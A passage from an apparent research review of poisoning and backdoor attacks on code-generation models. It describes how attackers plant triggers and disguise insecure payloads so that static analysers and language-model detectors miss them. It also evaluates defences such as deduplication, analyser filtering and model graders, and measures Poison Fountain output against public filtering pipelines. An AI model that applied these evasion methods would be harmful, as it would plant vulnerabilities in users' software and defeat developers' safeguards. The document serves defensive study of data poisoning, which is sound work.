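|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 7% → 64% | 7% → 77% | 6% → 73% |
| Weak encryption mode (ECB) | 5% → 57% | 9% → 69% | 12% → 13% |
| Unsafe deserialization | 5% → 41% | 3% → 14% | 1% → 12% |
| No certificate check | 5% → 17% | 4% → 15% | 11% → 22% |
| Too few hashing iterations | 1% → 1% | 1% → 1% | 1% → 0% |
| Cross-site scripting | 1% → 1% | 0% → 1% | 0% → 0% |

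The attack worked well for path traversal at every size, but for the other faults it worked only on some models or not at all. The researchers think two of the weaker payloads failed because they are rare ways to code very common tasks.

Semgrep found none of the altered code. The team ran it on 2,800 poisoned files for each fault, adding rules where Semgrep had none. For most payloads it flagged no files, and the few files it flagged contained an unrelated fault that predated the poisoning. On a comparison set with the payload in plain code, the rules flagged more than 80% of the files for every fault except path traversal. For path traversal they flagged only 1,120 of 2,800 files, because the rule requires evidence that the file name comes from a user.

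The poisoned files pass static analysis because they call functions that don't exist or use undefined names, so a rule that looks for the name of the insecure function has nothing to match. Python still loads such a file and raises an error only when it reaches the faulty line. A defender could check whether each function called actually exists in the library it is supposed to come from. That would probably catch many of these files, but it would also flag legitimate code written for an old version of the library or for a private one.

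Rubel and colleagues also tried a more ambitious attack, in which numbers in a comment specify which words of the prompt the model should combine into a payload. This would let the attacker choose the payload after training. The attack needed 10% of the data to be poisoned and worked reliably only when the model chose among at most five words, so the researchers see no practical use for it on models of this size.

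### Rewriting the payload with a language model

In *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) pointed out that a developer can defeat COVERT and TrojanPuzzle by removing comments and docstrings before training. Their attack, CodeBreaker, puts the payload back into working code but rewrites the payload so that static analysers don't recognise it, without changing what it does.

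Attacks can pass static analysis because an analyser's rules describe particular ways of writing a fault. Yan and colleagues sorted the rules for 247 vulnerabilities into three types. Some match a particular piece of text, some match a constant such as "false" in a particular position, and some trace a value from where it enters the program to where it does damage. A program can usually produce the same text, constant or data flow indirectly.

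The researchers had GPT-4 write the variants and kept those that passed three analysers (Semgrep, Bandit and Snyk Code). They then tested the variants on CodeQL and SonarCloud, which had not been used in the rewriting. They produced 50 variants for each of 15 faults. SonarCloud missed at least 94% of the variants for every fault it had a rule for. CodeQL did better, catching 38% of the variants for one fault and 18% for another, but it missed every variant for eight of the 15 faults.

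A developer could catch more poisoned code by running several analysers, but an attacker can download most of the same tools and needs only one variant that passes them all. A developer's private rules would be harder to evade because the attacker can't test against them.

A second round of rewriting was meant to evade language models used as vulnerability detectors. The team tested it on 30 faults, all of which GPT-4 had reported before the rewriting. Afterwards, GPT-4 reported no vulnerability in 25 cases and only unrelated ones in two. In the other three, it flagged a technique used to disguise the fault. Llama 3 missed 29 of the 30 and Gemini Advanced missed 25, although neither had been used in the rewriting. These models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of what a current model would catch.

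CodeBreaker was tested in a set-up close to that of the TrojanPuzzle experiments, on a CodeGen model with 350 million parameters trained on 80,000 Python files. Of these files, 140 contained the payload and 20 were unaltered companions. The source repositories all had at least 100 stars. With a comment as the trigger and cross-site scripting as the vulnerability, the version built to pass static analysers produced the payload in 45% of 400 suggestions after one pass through the data and 31% after three. Without the trigger, the payload appeared in at most two of the 400. TrojanPuzzle's rate in the same test was 4% to 11%.

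When the trigger was an import statement, the model was more likely to produce the payload without it. In one such test, after the first pass, 18% of suggestions for prompts without the trigger contained the payload. Users are more likely to notice a backdoor that activates this often without its trigger.

The model reproduces the rewritten form in its suggestions, so an analyser in the programmer's editor misses it too. Human review didn't help much either. Yan and colleagues had ten programmers, six of them with security experience, complete a task with the poisoned model, and all ten programs contained at least one of the two planted faults. The participants knew they were in a study but not that it was testing security, and they weren't working on their own software, so programmers on real projects might do somewhat better.

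### Coding style as the trigger

*Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) addresses a different problem for the attacker, how to get a trigger into the victim's prompt. Its attack uses code style as the trigger, so there is no suspicious word or comment to search for. Many teams automatically format their code to a fixed style. Among 100 leading Python repositories that contained code and accepted contributions, 68% required automatic formatting in their contribution rules.

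The attacker fine-tunes an open model in two rounds, first to write in the style of the prompt and then to write vulnerable code when the prompt is in a chosen trigger style. The main dataset has 119,125 Python programs covering five kinds of fault, and the models have 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters. The attack worked best on the 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-Coder, which wrote code with CWE-20 (improper input checking) for 95% of prompts in the trigger style. Its pass@1, the share of programming problems it solved on the first attempt, fell by less than 5% on two standard tests according to the abstract, or less than 6% according to the introduction. Tran and colleagues report that the attack withstood static analysis of the model's output and several attempts to remove the backdoor by further training.

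This is model poisoning, which no check on training data can prevent. Doing the same thing by planting files would probably be much harder. In the team's early experiments, existing models did not reliably recognise styles, and fine-tuning on vulnerable code from public repositories worked badly because the code was too varied and of poor quality. The attack needed a large purpose-built dataset and two training rounds in a fixed order, and someone who can only publish repositories controls neither the training order nor the rest of the data.

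### Removing comments and docstrings

Stripping all comments and docstrings from the training data would stop COVERT and TrojanPuzzle as published, because their poisoned text is entirely inside docstrings. It would also have stopped the main attack by Rubel and colleagues, which put the payload in working code but used a licence comment as the trigger. Without that comment, the model has no trigger to associate with the payload. An attacker could easily use an import statement as the trigger instead. CodeBreaker already works with triggers of that kind, so stripping would not stop it.

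None of the papers measured how stripping comments and docstrings affects a model, but the harm is probably large. Comments and docstrings pair English descriptions with code that implements them, and users expect a code model to turn such descriptions into programs. HumanEval, the test that most of these papers use to check that their poisoned models still work, consists of 164 problems that each begin with a docstring. A model trained on stripped code would have to learn how descriptions relate to code from other data.

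A more selective filter would discard much less useful text. COVERT places a whole program inside a docstring, which honest programmers rarely do. A developer could extract each docstring and remove it only if it parses as a long stretch of code. Running the analyser on the extracted code would also catch COVERT's payload. It would miss TrojanPuzzle's incomplete payload, but the length check would still flag the program containing it. Short, useful usage examples would stay. An attacker could mix sentences into the code so that it no longer parses, but it is not known how much that would weaken the attack.

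### Searching for repeated templates

TrojanPuzzle needs many copies of a file that differ in only a few words, which makes it vulnerable to near-duplicate removal. If two copies of a 200-token file differ in two places, the formula from the section on The Stack v2 gives a similarity of about 0.90, well above the usual threshold of 0.7. Ordinary deduplication should therefore reduce the 160 poisoned files to about ten. In the experiments, the researchers added the poisoned files to the fine-tuning set after removing duplicates, so the poisoned files were never deduplicated.

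Aghakhani and colleagues acknowledge that a search for duplicates could catch the poisoned files, but say an attacker can add random comment lines to make the files less similar. This doesn't work if the developer strips comments before looking for duplicates. The developer can then restore the comments in the remaining files, so the corpus loses little.

Rubel and colleagues tested a better approach, inserting the relevant functions into thousands of different files instead of copying a few files. They measured how this changed the share of insecure suggestions from the smallest model.

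| Attack and payload | With near-duplicates | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a token, path traversal | 66% | 64% |
| Copying a token, too few hashing iterations | 68% | 54% |
| Mapping a token, path traversal | 64% | 46% |
| Mapping a token, weak encryption mode | 57% | 57% |
| Mapping a token, unsafe deserialization | 41% | 22% |
| Mapping a token, no certificate check | 17% | 7% |

Deduplication requires nothing extra from the developer, since nearly all pipelines include it. It weakened the attack in most of these cases but did not stop the stronger attacks. The researchers suspect that part of the drop came from the odd combinations of functions in their new files. If so, an attack that used more natural files would weaken less.

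### Matching known payloads

A developer who has a list of insecure calls can search for them as plain text and drop every file that contains one. This discards less data than the other measures. In the 18,310 repositories that Aghakhani and colleagues collected, the cross-site scripting payload occurred seven times, the deserialization payload 87 times and the path traversal payload 504 times. Even if each occurrence were in a different file, dropping all of those files would remove less than 0.1% of the collection.

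The loss is concentrated in particular functions, though. In the data that Yan and colleagues used, 427 of 4,019 files that called a common function for fetching web pages had certificate checks turned off. A filter would remove about a tenth of the examples of that function, some of which may have been legitimate, such as tests on a private network. The path traversal payload is harmless unless a visitor can choose the file name, which a text search cannot determine.

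The bigger problem is that the search finds only what is on the list. It would catch SIMPLE and COVERT but miss the other data poisoning attacks described here. Against TrojanPuzzle, a defender could search for the visible part of the payload, A B, but would first have to know which part that was. An attacker can also use several versions of a payload so that some survive if others are detected. Yan and colleagues trained one model on three differently disguised versions of the same payload, 420 insecure files in all, and it produced all three. A defender who removed only one or two would have left the rest in place.

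### Looking inside the trained model

Another defence, spectral signatures, uses the trained model to flag unusual training examples. It did poorly in the earliest autocompletion experiments, but Rubel and colleagues had better results. Discarding the most unusual 2.5% to 3.2% of the training data removed 80% of the poisoned files for every attack except the one with numbered words. By my calculation from their precision figures, the harmless files discarded by mistake would have made up only 0.4% to 1.2% of the training set.

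Yan and colleagues, however, found that the same method flagged 70% of the poisoned files but also 80% of the harmless ones. Their test had only 20 files of each kind, so it is weaker evidence than the good results, but those came from favourable conditions. At least one file in 50 was poisoned, which makes the poisoned group large enough to stand out. The defender also has to guess that share in advance. Removing every poisoned file would have meant discarding between 3.6% and 85% of the data, depending on the attack. Even when the method works, the developer has to train a model, clean the data and train again, which would roughly double the cost of pretraining.

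Aghakhani and colleagues tried the other defence, fine-pruning, on the path traversal backdoor, retraining the model on 10,000 clean files. After ten passes, the share of prompts that produced the payload fell from 80% to 55% for SIMPLE and from 55% to 25% for TrojanPuzzle. When ten of the 10,000 files were poisoned, three passes had almost no effect. Rubel and colleagues used 3 gigabytes of clean data instead and nearly eliminated most of their backdoors, with no loss in the model's general performance. They had used the same amount of data for the original fine-tuning, so a developer with that much code known to be clean could have trained on it from the start.

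### Payloads that are not faults

Everything above assumes that the payload is insecure code. Aghakhani and colleagues give a counterexample in which a cloud company poisons a model to suggest the company's own libraries instead of a rival's. The suggested code works and has no vulnerability, so no rule in any analyser applies to it, whether the developer runs the analyser on the training data or on the model's suggestions. For this reason, the researchers did not discuss analysing the suggestions.

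The SIMPLE attack is enough for an attacker with this aim, who doesn't need to hide code in docstrings, leave out tokens or disguise the payload. The files can be well written, original, signed by their real author and published under the company's own name, so they would also pass the provenance checks. Many companies already publish many example projects to promote their products, and a file written to promote a product may be identical to one written to influence a model.

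The obvious filter would drop files that use the favoured library or cap their share of the corpus. Dropping them would also remove every legitimate example of how to use the library. A cap would preserve some examples, but the developer would have to decide how popular each library should be, and a new library that is spreading quickly for good reasons would look like one an attacker is promoting.

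The same method could do more serious harm than commercial favouritism. Someone who controls a little-known package could teach models to recommend it while it is still harmless, then add malware once enough programmers have installed it. An analyser would not flag the training files because the code in them would be harmless at the time.

### What fine-tuning experiments say about pretraining

All of these experiments fine-tuned a pretrained model on a relatively small dataset. The results therefore apply most directly to a company that downloads an open model and fine-tunes it on code from GitHub, which is common.

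In pretraining, far more clean code surrounds the planted files. The Stack v2 had about 57 million Python files after deduplication, so 160 poisoned files would be about one in 350,000, compared with one in 500 in the main TrojanPuzzle test. Results differ on how much this matters. Aghakhani and colleagues saw little change when they halved the poisoned share while keeping the number of poisoned files the same. In a similar test by Yan and colleagues, two of the three versions of their attack became clearly weaker and the third held steady.

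Results from Rubel and colleagues also cast doubt on whether the attack works at the lowest shares of poisoned data. They tested their own version of TrojanPuzzle, with the payload in working code, on the path traversal fault. At a 0.2% share, the model gave the payload in 13% of suggestions with the trigger and 12% without it, so it had become generally less secure but had not learned the backdoor. At 1%, the figures were 64% and 7%. They varied the number of poisoned files and the share together, so the test can't show which caused the difference. For the hashing fault, the trigger already worked at 0.2%.

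In these experiments, the model also learns from the poisoned files near the end of its training, whereas a pretrained model goes through other stages before anyone uses it. The starting models had already been trained on a lot of public code, including some with the same faults. Aghakhani and colleagues found cross-site scripting the hardest payload to plant and attribute this to its rarity in public code, which presumably gave the model too few earlier examples for the attack to work easily. An attacker who poisoned pretraining data would have to teach the model both the payload and the substitution from scratch.

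## Cleaning code datasets with static analysers and model graders

TrojanPuzzle and later attacks show how an attacker can evade a static analyser, but not how an analyser affects a training set when nobody is trying to evade it. Researchers have since filtered training code with analysers and measured the results. Filtering considerably reduced ordinary faults but was much less effective at finding planted code, even when the attacker had not tried to disguise it.

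### Removing flagged code before fine-tuning

Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Quality In, Quality Out*, ran Semgrep on 4.4 million Python functions from the first version of The Stack, using 686 rules, 582 of them about security. Semgrep flagged 219,723 functions (4.98%) and could not parse another 37,253 (0.84%). The team then fine-tuned two copies of DeepSeek-Coder, an open code model with 1.3 billion parameters, one on the full set and the other on the set without the flagged and unparsable functions. Each model generated its own version of the same 551,641 functions, and the team ran Semgrep on the output.

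| | Full training set | Cleaned training set |
|---|---|---|
| Functions with at least one fault | 5.85% | 2.16% |
| Functions with syntax errors | 7.13% | 6.68% |
| HumanEval problems solved at the first attempt | 51% | 50% |
| Faults of all kinds | 73,251 | 22,466 |
| Security faults | about 5,030 | about 2,760 |

Removing about 6% of the data cut the share of faulty functions by nearly two-thirds, with no statistically significant difference in correctness. This is a much better trade-off than a star filter, which removed more data and made models worse.

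Security faults fell by about 45%, compared with 69% for faults of all kinds. The security figures, in the last row of the table, are the total faults multiplied by the share that concerned security. More than half of the problems Semgrep flagged in the training set were lapses in good practice, such as opening a text file without specifying its encoding. Only a fifth of the flagged functions, or about 1% of the training set, had a security problem. The model may also have learned insecure coding patterns from the large amount of public code it was pretrained on before the cleaning.

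The results may look better than they are because the researchers used the same analyser, Semgrep, to clean the data and to grade the models. Any fault that Semgrep can't recognise stayed in the training set and also went uncounted in the models' output. The researchers checked 400 of Semgrep's reports by hand and found 97.75% correct, but this check doesn't measure how many faults Semgrep missed. Some correct reports also matter little. In one example, the first model used MD5, an obsolete hash function, to turn a vehicle listing's number into a code, and the second used the stronger SHA-256. MD5 is probably harmless for labelling a car advert, though it is a real weakness when used to protect passwords.

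*Taught by the Flawed* (Xia and Alalfi, 2025) is a smaller experiment that adds little evidence. Xia and Alalfi used the analyser Bandit to remove 6,965 of 113,811 Python functions, about 6%, and compared two models on five prompts. The model trained on cleaned data wrote a safer database query for one prompt, but most of the other answers were too broken to judge.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (*aiXcoder-7B*, 2024) ran the static analyser SonarQube over their pretraining source code and deleted the files in which it found problems. They don't give the number of files removed in their description of the pipeline.

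Deleting whole files removes more code than deleting only the flagged functions. If 1% of functions have a security problem and each file contains ten functions, up to about 10% of files would have at least one problem. If the analyser uses all 686 rules and flags 5% of functions, up to about 40% of files would be affected. Faults probably cluster in badly written files, which would lower both percentages, but a developer who filters by file should still limit the analyser to its security rules.

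### Poison without a trigger

The faults in these experiments were accidental. To test whether an analyser can find deliberate ones, Cristina Improta used an attack that Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators*. Each training sample pairs an English description of a task with a short piece of Python. The attacker leaves the description alone and replaces the safe code with a vulnerable equivalent, for example by switching off the certificate check on a secure connection. The attack has no special trigger, so any ordinary request for that task can produce the vulnerable code.

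When Cotroneo and colleagues poisoned 20 samples, or 2.9% of the dataset, CodeT5+ (220 million parameters) wrote vulnerable code for 33% to 41% of the relevant test prompts, depending on the kind of fault. With 40 poisoned samples, the highest rate was 81%. Models trained only on safe code wrote no vulnerable code. The attack barely changed how closely the pretrained models' output matched the reference answers, so a developer would not have noticed a drop in quality. However, the models were small and the datasets tiny, and an attacker could not expect to poison anywhere near 3% of a pretraining corpus.

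In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, Improta enlarged the dataset and poisoned between 0% and 20% of a 1,200-sample training set. She fine-tuned CodeBERT, CodeT5+ and AST-T5 on it and compared three ways of finding the poisoned samples. Semgrep did best. It scans the data directly, so its results don't depend on the model.

| Poisoned share | Poisoned samples caught | Poisoned samples missed | Safe samples flagged |
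|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | – | 91 of 1,200 |
| 5% | 35 | 25 | 80 of 1,140 |
| 10% | 73 | 47 | 62 of 1,080 |
| 20% | 149 | 91 | 38 of 960 |

Semgrep's recall was about 60% at every level, although the attacker did not try to evade it. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) notes that analysers mainly detect local, syntactic weaknesses and miss most flaws in logic, authentication and configuration, which may partly explain Semgrep's recall.

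Semgrep's false alarms fell as the number of poisoned samples rose. Each poisoned sample replaced a safe one, and adding 240 of them removed 53 false alarms. This suggests that Semgrep had been flagging about 22% of the safe code that the attacker replaced, compared with 4% of the rest. If so, it was especially likely to discard correct code for security-sensitive tasks, which is the code a model most needs in order to learn how to do those tasks safely.

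The false positive rate of 7.6% on clean data is not directly comparable with the 97.75% of reports that Improta and Tufano's team judged correct. The first figure is the share of safe samples that Semgrep flagged, and the second is the share of Semgrep's reports that described a real problem. The smaller dataset also consists largely of code for security-related tasks, which gives an analyser more to flag.

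Spectral signatures and activation clustering, which examine the trained model instead, did worse. With 5% of the data poisoned, spectral signatures found 28% of the poisoned samples for CodeT5+, 10% for CodeBERT and 8% for AST-T5. One version of activation clustering marked 61% of a clean training set as poisoned. Both methods work best when a trigger gives the poisoned samples something in common, which probably explains why Rubel and colleagues had better results with spectral signatures. Code can also harm a model without containing a vulnerability. *Train in Vain* (2026) describes code that still works normally but has been altered to spoil a model's training, and CodeQL could not distinguish it from clean code.

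### Why most flagged files are harmless

In Improta's test, 30% of the samples that Semgrep flagged were poisoned when 5% of all samples were poisoned, and 80% were when the overall share was 20%. The analyser had hardly improved, and the increase came mainly from having more poison to find and less clean code to flag by mistake. Poison is extremely rare in a real corpus, so the share of flagged samples that are poisoned is lower.

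Let *p* be the poisoned share of the corpus, *r* the filter's recall and *f* its false positive rate. The share of flagged files that are poisoned is

*rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

*StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* reports that BigCode scanned 654 million files for malware. If 250 of them were poisoned, a filter with a false positive rate of 1% would flag about 6.5 million harmless files. Even if it also caught all 250 poisoned files, they would make up about 0.004% of the files it flagged.

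| Recall | False positive rate | Harmless files flagged | Poisoned files flagged | Poisoned share of flagged files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 6.5 million | 250 | 1 in 26,000 |
| 100% | 0.1% | 654,000 | 250 | 1 in 2,600 |
| 100% | 0.01% | 65,400 | 250 | 1 in 260 |
| 58% | 7% | 46 million | 145 | 1 in 316,000 |

The last row uses Semgrep's results at the 5% poisoned share. It probably overstates the false alarms, since most code in a general corpus has nothing to do with security. For even half of the flagged files to be poisoned, a filter with perfect recall could wrongly flag only one harmless file in 2.6 million.

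The filter can still be useful if the developer deletes whatever it flags. Losing 1% of a corpus would be well worth it to remove every poisoned file, and the fine-tuning experiment suggests that a model can lose more than that without getting worse at short problems. Poor recall limits the benefit more than the lost data does. If Semgrep catches 58% of planted files, an attacker who needs 250 to get through has to publish about 600, which is a small obstacle.

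The low base rate of poisoned files is a serious problem for anyone who wants to find the attack as well as remove it. At one minute per file, reviewing the 6.5 million flagged files would take about 109,000 hours, or 55 people working for a year. Each reviewer would come across a poisoned file about once every 11 weeks. A random sample of 10,000 flagged files would have about a one-in-three chance of including any poisoned files.

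The reviewer also might not recognise the poison. A missing certificate check looks the same whether the programmer was careless, was testing on a private network or wanted to influence a model. Reviewers would do better to look at groups of files, because a pattern can be suspicious even when no single file is. For example, 250 files might share an unusual fault and come from accounts created in the same month.

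### Security lessons and other rare code

A 1% loss is also worse than it sounds, because the filter doesn't remove files at random. Security courses include programs with deliberate faults, analysers' documentation shows insecure examples next to their corrections, and analysers' test suites are full of code that their rules should flag. The filter would remove much of this material but very little code for, say, drawing charts. Cotroneo and colleagues' dataset draws on two earlier collections whose sources included the documentation for CodeQL and Sonar's analysers, so the filter could easily discard the kind of material that researchers use to study insecure code.

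Losing examples that show a fault next to its explanation could make a model worse at reviewing code, since a model trained on few of them may not recognise faults. No experiment here tested this. HumanEval would not reveal the loss because its problems are short and general.

Developers could exempt teaching material, but then an attacker could describe a poisoned file as a lesson. It might be safer to keep the flagged files and label them as insecure at the top, much as StarCoder's developers labelled files with their star counts. The model could then learn to associate such code with the label, though it is unclear whether it would also avoid writing such code in its ordinary answers.

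### What model graders score

Many developers now also use a language model to judge quality, which is more flexible than a fixed rule. *Seed-Coder* includes the full prompt its developers used to have DeepSeek-V2-Chat, a large model, grade a sample of files. Under this prompt, the model writes a short explanation and then a rating out of 10. The criteria for a high rating include comments, consistent formatting, sensible names and short functions that each do one clear task. Files that consist mostly of configuration, data or generated code get a zero.

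A program with one wrong encryption setting can have all of those good qualities. It doesn't need a high score, because the developers discarded only about the lowest-scoring tenth. The rule against files with almost no logic might catch an installation script that contains little besides a download command, but an attacker could put the same command in a longer program.

The developers illustrate the criterion on logical errors with a tidy program that prints the wrong message for some temperatures. This criterion helps only if the large model grading the code recognises faulty code as a careful person would. The smaller model that scored the whole corpus had to learn this judgement from a single number per file, because the developers dropped the large model's explanations. On 1,178 test files, its predictions differed from the large model's scores by 0.91 points on average, so it could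 easily miss a one-point deduction for a subtle error.

Graders can also give a text a high score for its presentation rather than its content. When the *Seed-Coder* developers graded web pages, documentation and shopping sites scored well because they were neatly formatted, while forums scored poorly despite useful discussions. The team had to correct for this. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) shows that rewriting a text in the style of Wikipedia can raise its score enough to get it into a training set. An attacker can spend almost nothing to have a language model tidy a planted file in the same way.

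Other developers combine graders with further checks. The pipeline in *Every Sample Matters* (2025) scores data using rules, a language model and human scorers, and reprocesses data if the combined score is below a threshold such as 85 out of 100. Human scorers can cover only a sample, which is unlikely to include a few hundred planted files.

### What grading costs

The computation required is no longer a strong reason to avoid grading every file. Scoring a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, and training on it roughly six. Seed-Coder's scorer has 1.3 billion parameters and processed about 1.1 trillion tokens, assuming it read each file in full. The finished model has 8 billion parameters and a training corpus of 6 trillion tokens. Scoring therefore needed about 1% as much computation as one pass of training.

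A larger grader costs more but is still affordable. At an assumed price of $0.10 per million tokens, reading 654 million files of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $65,000. Having the grader write explanations would increase the cost, perhaps several times over.

### Tests of graders against poison

*Seed-Coder* measures how closely its scorer agrees with the larger model and how well models trained on the filtered data perform. Neither test involves an adversary, and nobody appears to have published a test of this scorer on planted code.

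Tests of quality filters on other kinds of training data give mixed results. *Winter Soldier* (2025) found that an off-the-shelf Nvidia quality classifier rated all of its poisoned texts as low quality, but the texts had not been designed to look natural. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe!* (2026) tested several selection methods on fine-tuning data. They removed much of the openly harmful material but did not reliably catch malicious samples that looked benign, and they sometimes discarded useful data. Screening for safety instead of quality also has limits. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

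A developer could ask a grader whether a file contains a security fault. The answer should be separate from the quality score, because in a combined score good formatting could offset a vulnerability. Training a small scorer for this would be harder than training one for quality. If about 1% of files had such a fault, a sample the size of *Seed-Coder*'s would contain only about 2,200 faulty files, spread over 21 languages and many kinds of vulnerability.

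The large model could instead check only the files an analyser has flagged. Reading 6.5 million files would cost about $650 at the price above. If the model wrongly confirmed 1% of the harmless ones, about 65,000 files would remain, and one in 260 of them would be poisoned, assuming neither check had missed any. In practice more harmless files would probably remain, because the two checks would make some of the same mistakes, especially on security lessons. The model also couldn't catch any poison the analyser had missed, which was about 40% of it in Improta's test.

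## Poison Fountain code in a standard filtering pipeline

In most experiments so far, the researchers made the planted code themselves. Poison Fountain, by contrast, is a public web service that anyone can use against AI crawlers. It generates a new piece of faulty code or text for every request. A website owner configures a server to forward crawlers' requests to the service, and the crawler receives the faulty material instead of a real page.

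Futurism covered Poison Fountain in January 2026, about a week after its public launch, though Zhang and colleagues date its release to December 2025. On the project's website, the makers call machine intelligence a threat to the human species and say they want to damage it. One member told The Register, a technology news site, that regulation can't stop the technology now that it has spread worldwide. That member is also the only source for the claim that the group's members work for major US AI companies.

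The project seems to depend heavily on one person. Its developer started a Reddit forum for it in February 2026, wrote more than half of the posts there and announced 11 new versions of the generator by June. Each version reached every participating website immediately, so a filter tuned to one month's output could be out of date the next. Zhang and colleagues also examined 45 Reddit threads about the service, and in about 12 of them someone claimed to have deployed it.

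Poison Fountain serves its code to web crawlers, but the large code corpora collect files from repositories. Slopinator, another tool released in 2026, can reach these corpora because it wraps poisoned code in repositories and uploads them to GitHub. Zhang and colleagues found only two mentions of Slopinator on Reddit. They did not test it, because that would have meant creating accounts and publishing the repositories.

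### What the service sends out

Zhang's team collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain in August 2026. About half were code (1,003) and nearly all the rest were text (968). Three annotators read a random sample of 164 code files and 158 texts. They counted a document as defective if it used a function or type that doesn't exist, misused a real one, stated a false fact or contained broken logic.

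By majority vote, 109 of the 164 code files (66.5%) were defective. The most common faults were misuse of real functions, in 57.9% of the files, and broken logic, in 56.7%. One Swift program, which called only real functions, was meant to save a value if there was one and record an empty entry otherwise. Its two branches were swapped, so it recorded an empty entry when there was a value to save.

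The annotators found nothing wrong with the other third of the code, so even a crawler that collected only Poison Fountain output would get a good deal of usable code. They did not audit ordinary GitHub code in the same way, and it also contains many mistakes, so the study can't show how much worse than normal the Poison Fountain code is.

The code also looks normal by simple automatic measures. It parsed in 99.7% of cases. Only 3.0% of the files imported something the researchers' check could not find, compared with 10.0% in a sample from The Stack. Among Python files that used the standard library, 3.4% referred to a name that doesn't exist in it, compared with 3.8% for real code. Checking that functions exist might catch some of the attacks built to evade static analysis, but it would therefore catch little of this code.

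### What the filters removed

The researchers ran the Poison Fountain code through a reproduction of the StarCoder2 pipeline. The reproduction covered near-duplicate removal and the rules against generated files, overlong lines, markup and files with too few letters and digits. For comparison, they used 2,000 files from The Stack and 2,000 unfiltered files from 104 GitHub repositories with 5 to 500 stars.

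| Source of the code | Survival rate |
|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 93.6% |
| Unfiltered GitHub files | 95.0% |
| The Stack | 95.3% |

The pipeline removed 6.4% of Poison Fountain files (its recall as a defence against poisoning) and 5.0% of GitHub files (its false positive rate). This gap of 1.4 percentage points could easily be chance in samples of this size, and the filtering is hardly better than deleting files at random. To get 250 files into the corpus, an attacker would need to have about 267 collected, compared with 263 for an honest programmer.

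The filters did not pick out the faulty files either. Of the audited code, 66.5% was defective before filtering and 65.2% afterwards, a difference of about two files. A file with swapped branches has the same line lengths and proportion of letters as a correct one.

The public filtering pipeline gave almost no protection against Poison Fountain code. The reproduction left out BigCode's licence rules and malware scan, but neither would be likely to stop code like this. TechRadar's *The poison AI movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that poisoning is hard because AI companies filter, clean and review their data first. That may be true of companies with private checks.

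Poison Fountain's text fared differently. The team ran it through three public pipelines for web text, those of FineWeb, C4 and DCLM-Baseline.

| Kind of text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Unfiltered web pages, all languages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

The low figures reflect the format of Poison Fountain text more than any detection of poisoning. Most of the text is written like technical documentation, and one rule, which requires most words to contain a letter, accounted for 97.2% of its removals. That rule removes real documentation at an even higher rate. FineWeb kept 27 of the audited texts, and 23 of those were defective. Applied directly, DCLM-Baseline's quality classifier rated 42.6% of the Poison Fountain text as good enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of real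 English web pages. Like the model graders for code, the classifier can reward a text for its presentation.

### The same test with TrojanPuzzle files

Poison Fountain's effect on models is unknown, so the study also tested files from TrojanPuzzle, an attack known to work. These files teach a model an insecure call without ever containing it in full. The researchers paired each poisoned file with its clean original, using 60 pairs for each of three variants of the attack. The poisoned files' survival rate was 0 to 3.3 percentage points lower than the clean files', a difference of at most two files per variant.

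This confirms that the formatting rules don't detect TrojanPuzzle, but it is weaker evidence about near-duplicate removal, which should catch most of the similar copies that a real attack uses. The differences are small, so the 60 files in each variant probably did not include large groups of such copies.

### Language models as fault-finders

Noticing that code has its branches the wrong way round takes close reading, and three people labelled 322 documents in this study. Zhang and colleagues tested whether language models could replace them by giving six models the same criteria. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The human annotators reached 0.92 among themselves. The models' agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57.

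Some models flagged about as many documents as the human annotators did, but often different ones. GPT-5.4-mini marked 64.6% of the documents as defective, close to the annotators' 68.0%, but its kappa was only 0.48. All six models missed broken logic and misused functions more often than the annotators did. They were better at spotting invented names and false facts, which a reader can check without following the whole program.

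Kimi-K2 had the best result. Its 80% accuracy and the share of documents it flagged imply that it caught about 79% of the defective documents and wrongly flagged about 18% of the sound ones. Filtering at that error rate would lose a lot of usable training data, though the rate on ordinary repositories could be quite different. The six models were small or fairly old by August 2026, and each used a single fixed prompt. A stronger model that could run the code and consult the documentation would probably do better, at a much higher cost per file.

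A developer can't rely on searching for known samples, because the service writes new material for every request. Each fault that the annotators confirmed appeared only once in the 2,000 responses. The strings that repeated were harmless, such as licence notices and the names of real functions. A filter that flagged every name missing from a reference list built from half of The Stack marked 61.5% of the genuine names in the other half as fabricated.

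### How much has reached a crawler

Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages that many developers use to build text corpora. Its six monthly crawls from January to June 2026 contain 14 pages from Poison Fountain's own address, ten of code and four of text. All 14 are different, and all ten code pages passed the reproduced StarCoder2 filters. The researchers also checked one third-party website that had deployed the service and found no record of it in Common Crawl.

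Fourteen pages are far too few to sabotage a model, but the true number could be higher. The search was limited to addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit, and a page served through an ordinary website would be hard to recognise. Companies that run their own crawlers also don't publish what they collect.

None of the 14 pages could have entered the large code corpora by this route, because those corpora take files from repositories. Neither The Stack v2 nor The Stack v3 can contain Poison Fountain code from any source, because both crawls ended before the service existed. The 93.6% survival rate therefore applies only to a future crawl, and only if someone puts the code on GitHub.

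Zhang and colleagues found one case of a tool's output in a finished corpus. The tool was Nepenthes, a crawler tarpit, which traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Common Crawl captured 36 pages from one such maze in two of its 2025 crawls, and one of them is in FineWeb. The team's reproduction of the FineWeb pipeline kept 3.0% of archived pages from that maze. At that rate, it would keep about one of the 36. A single page is weak evidence, but it suggests that the reproduction behaves like the real pipeline.

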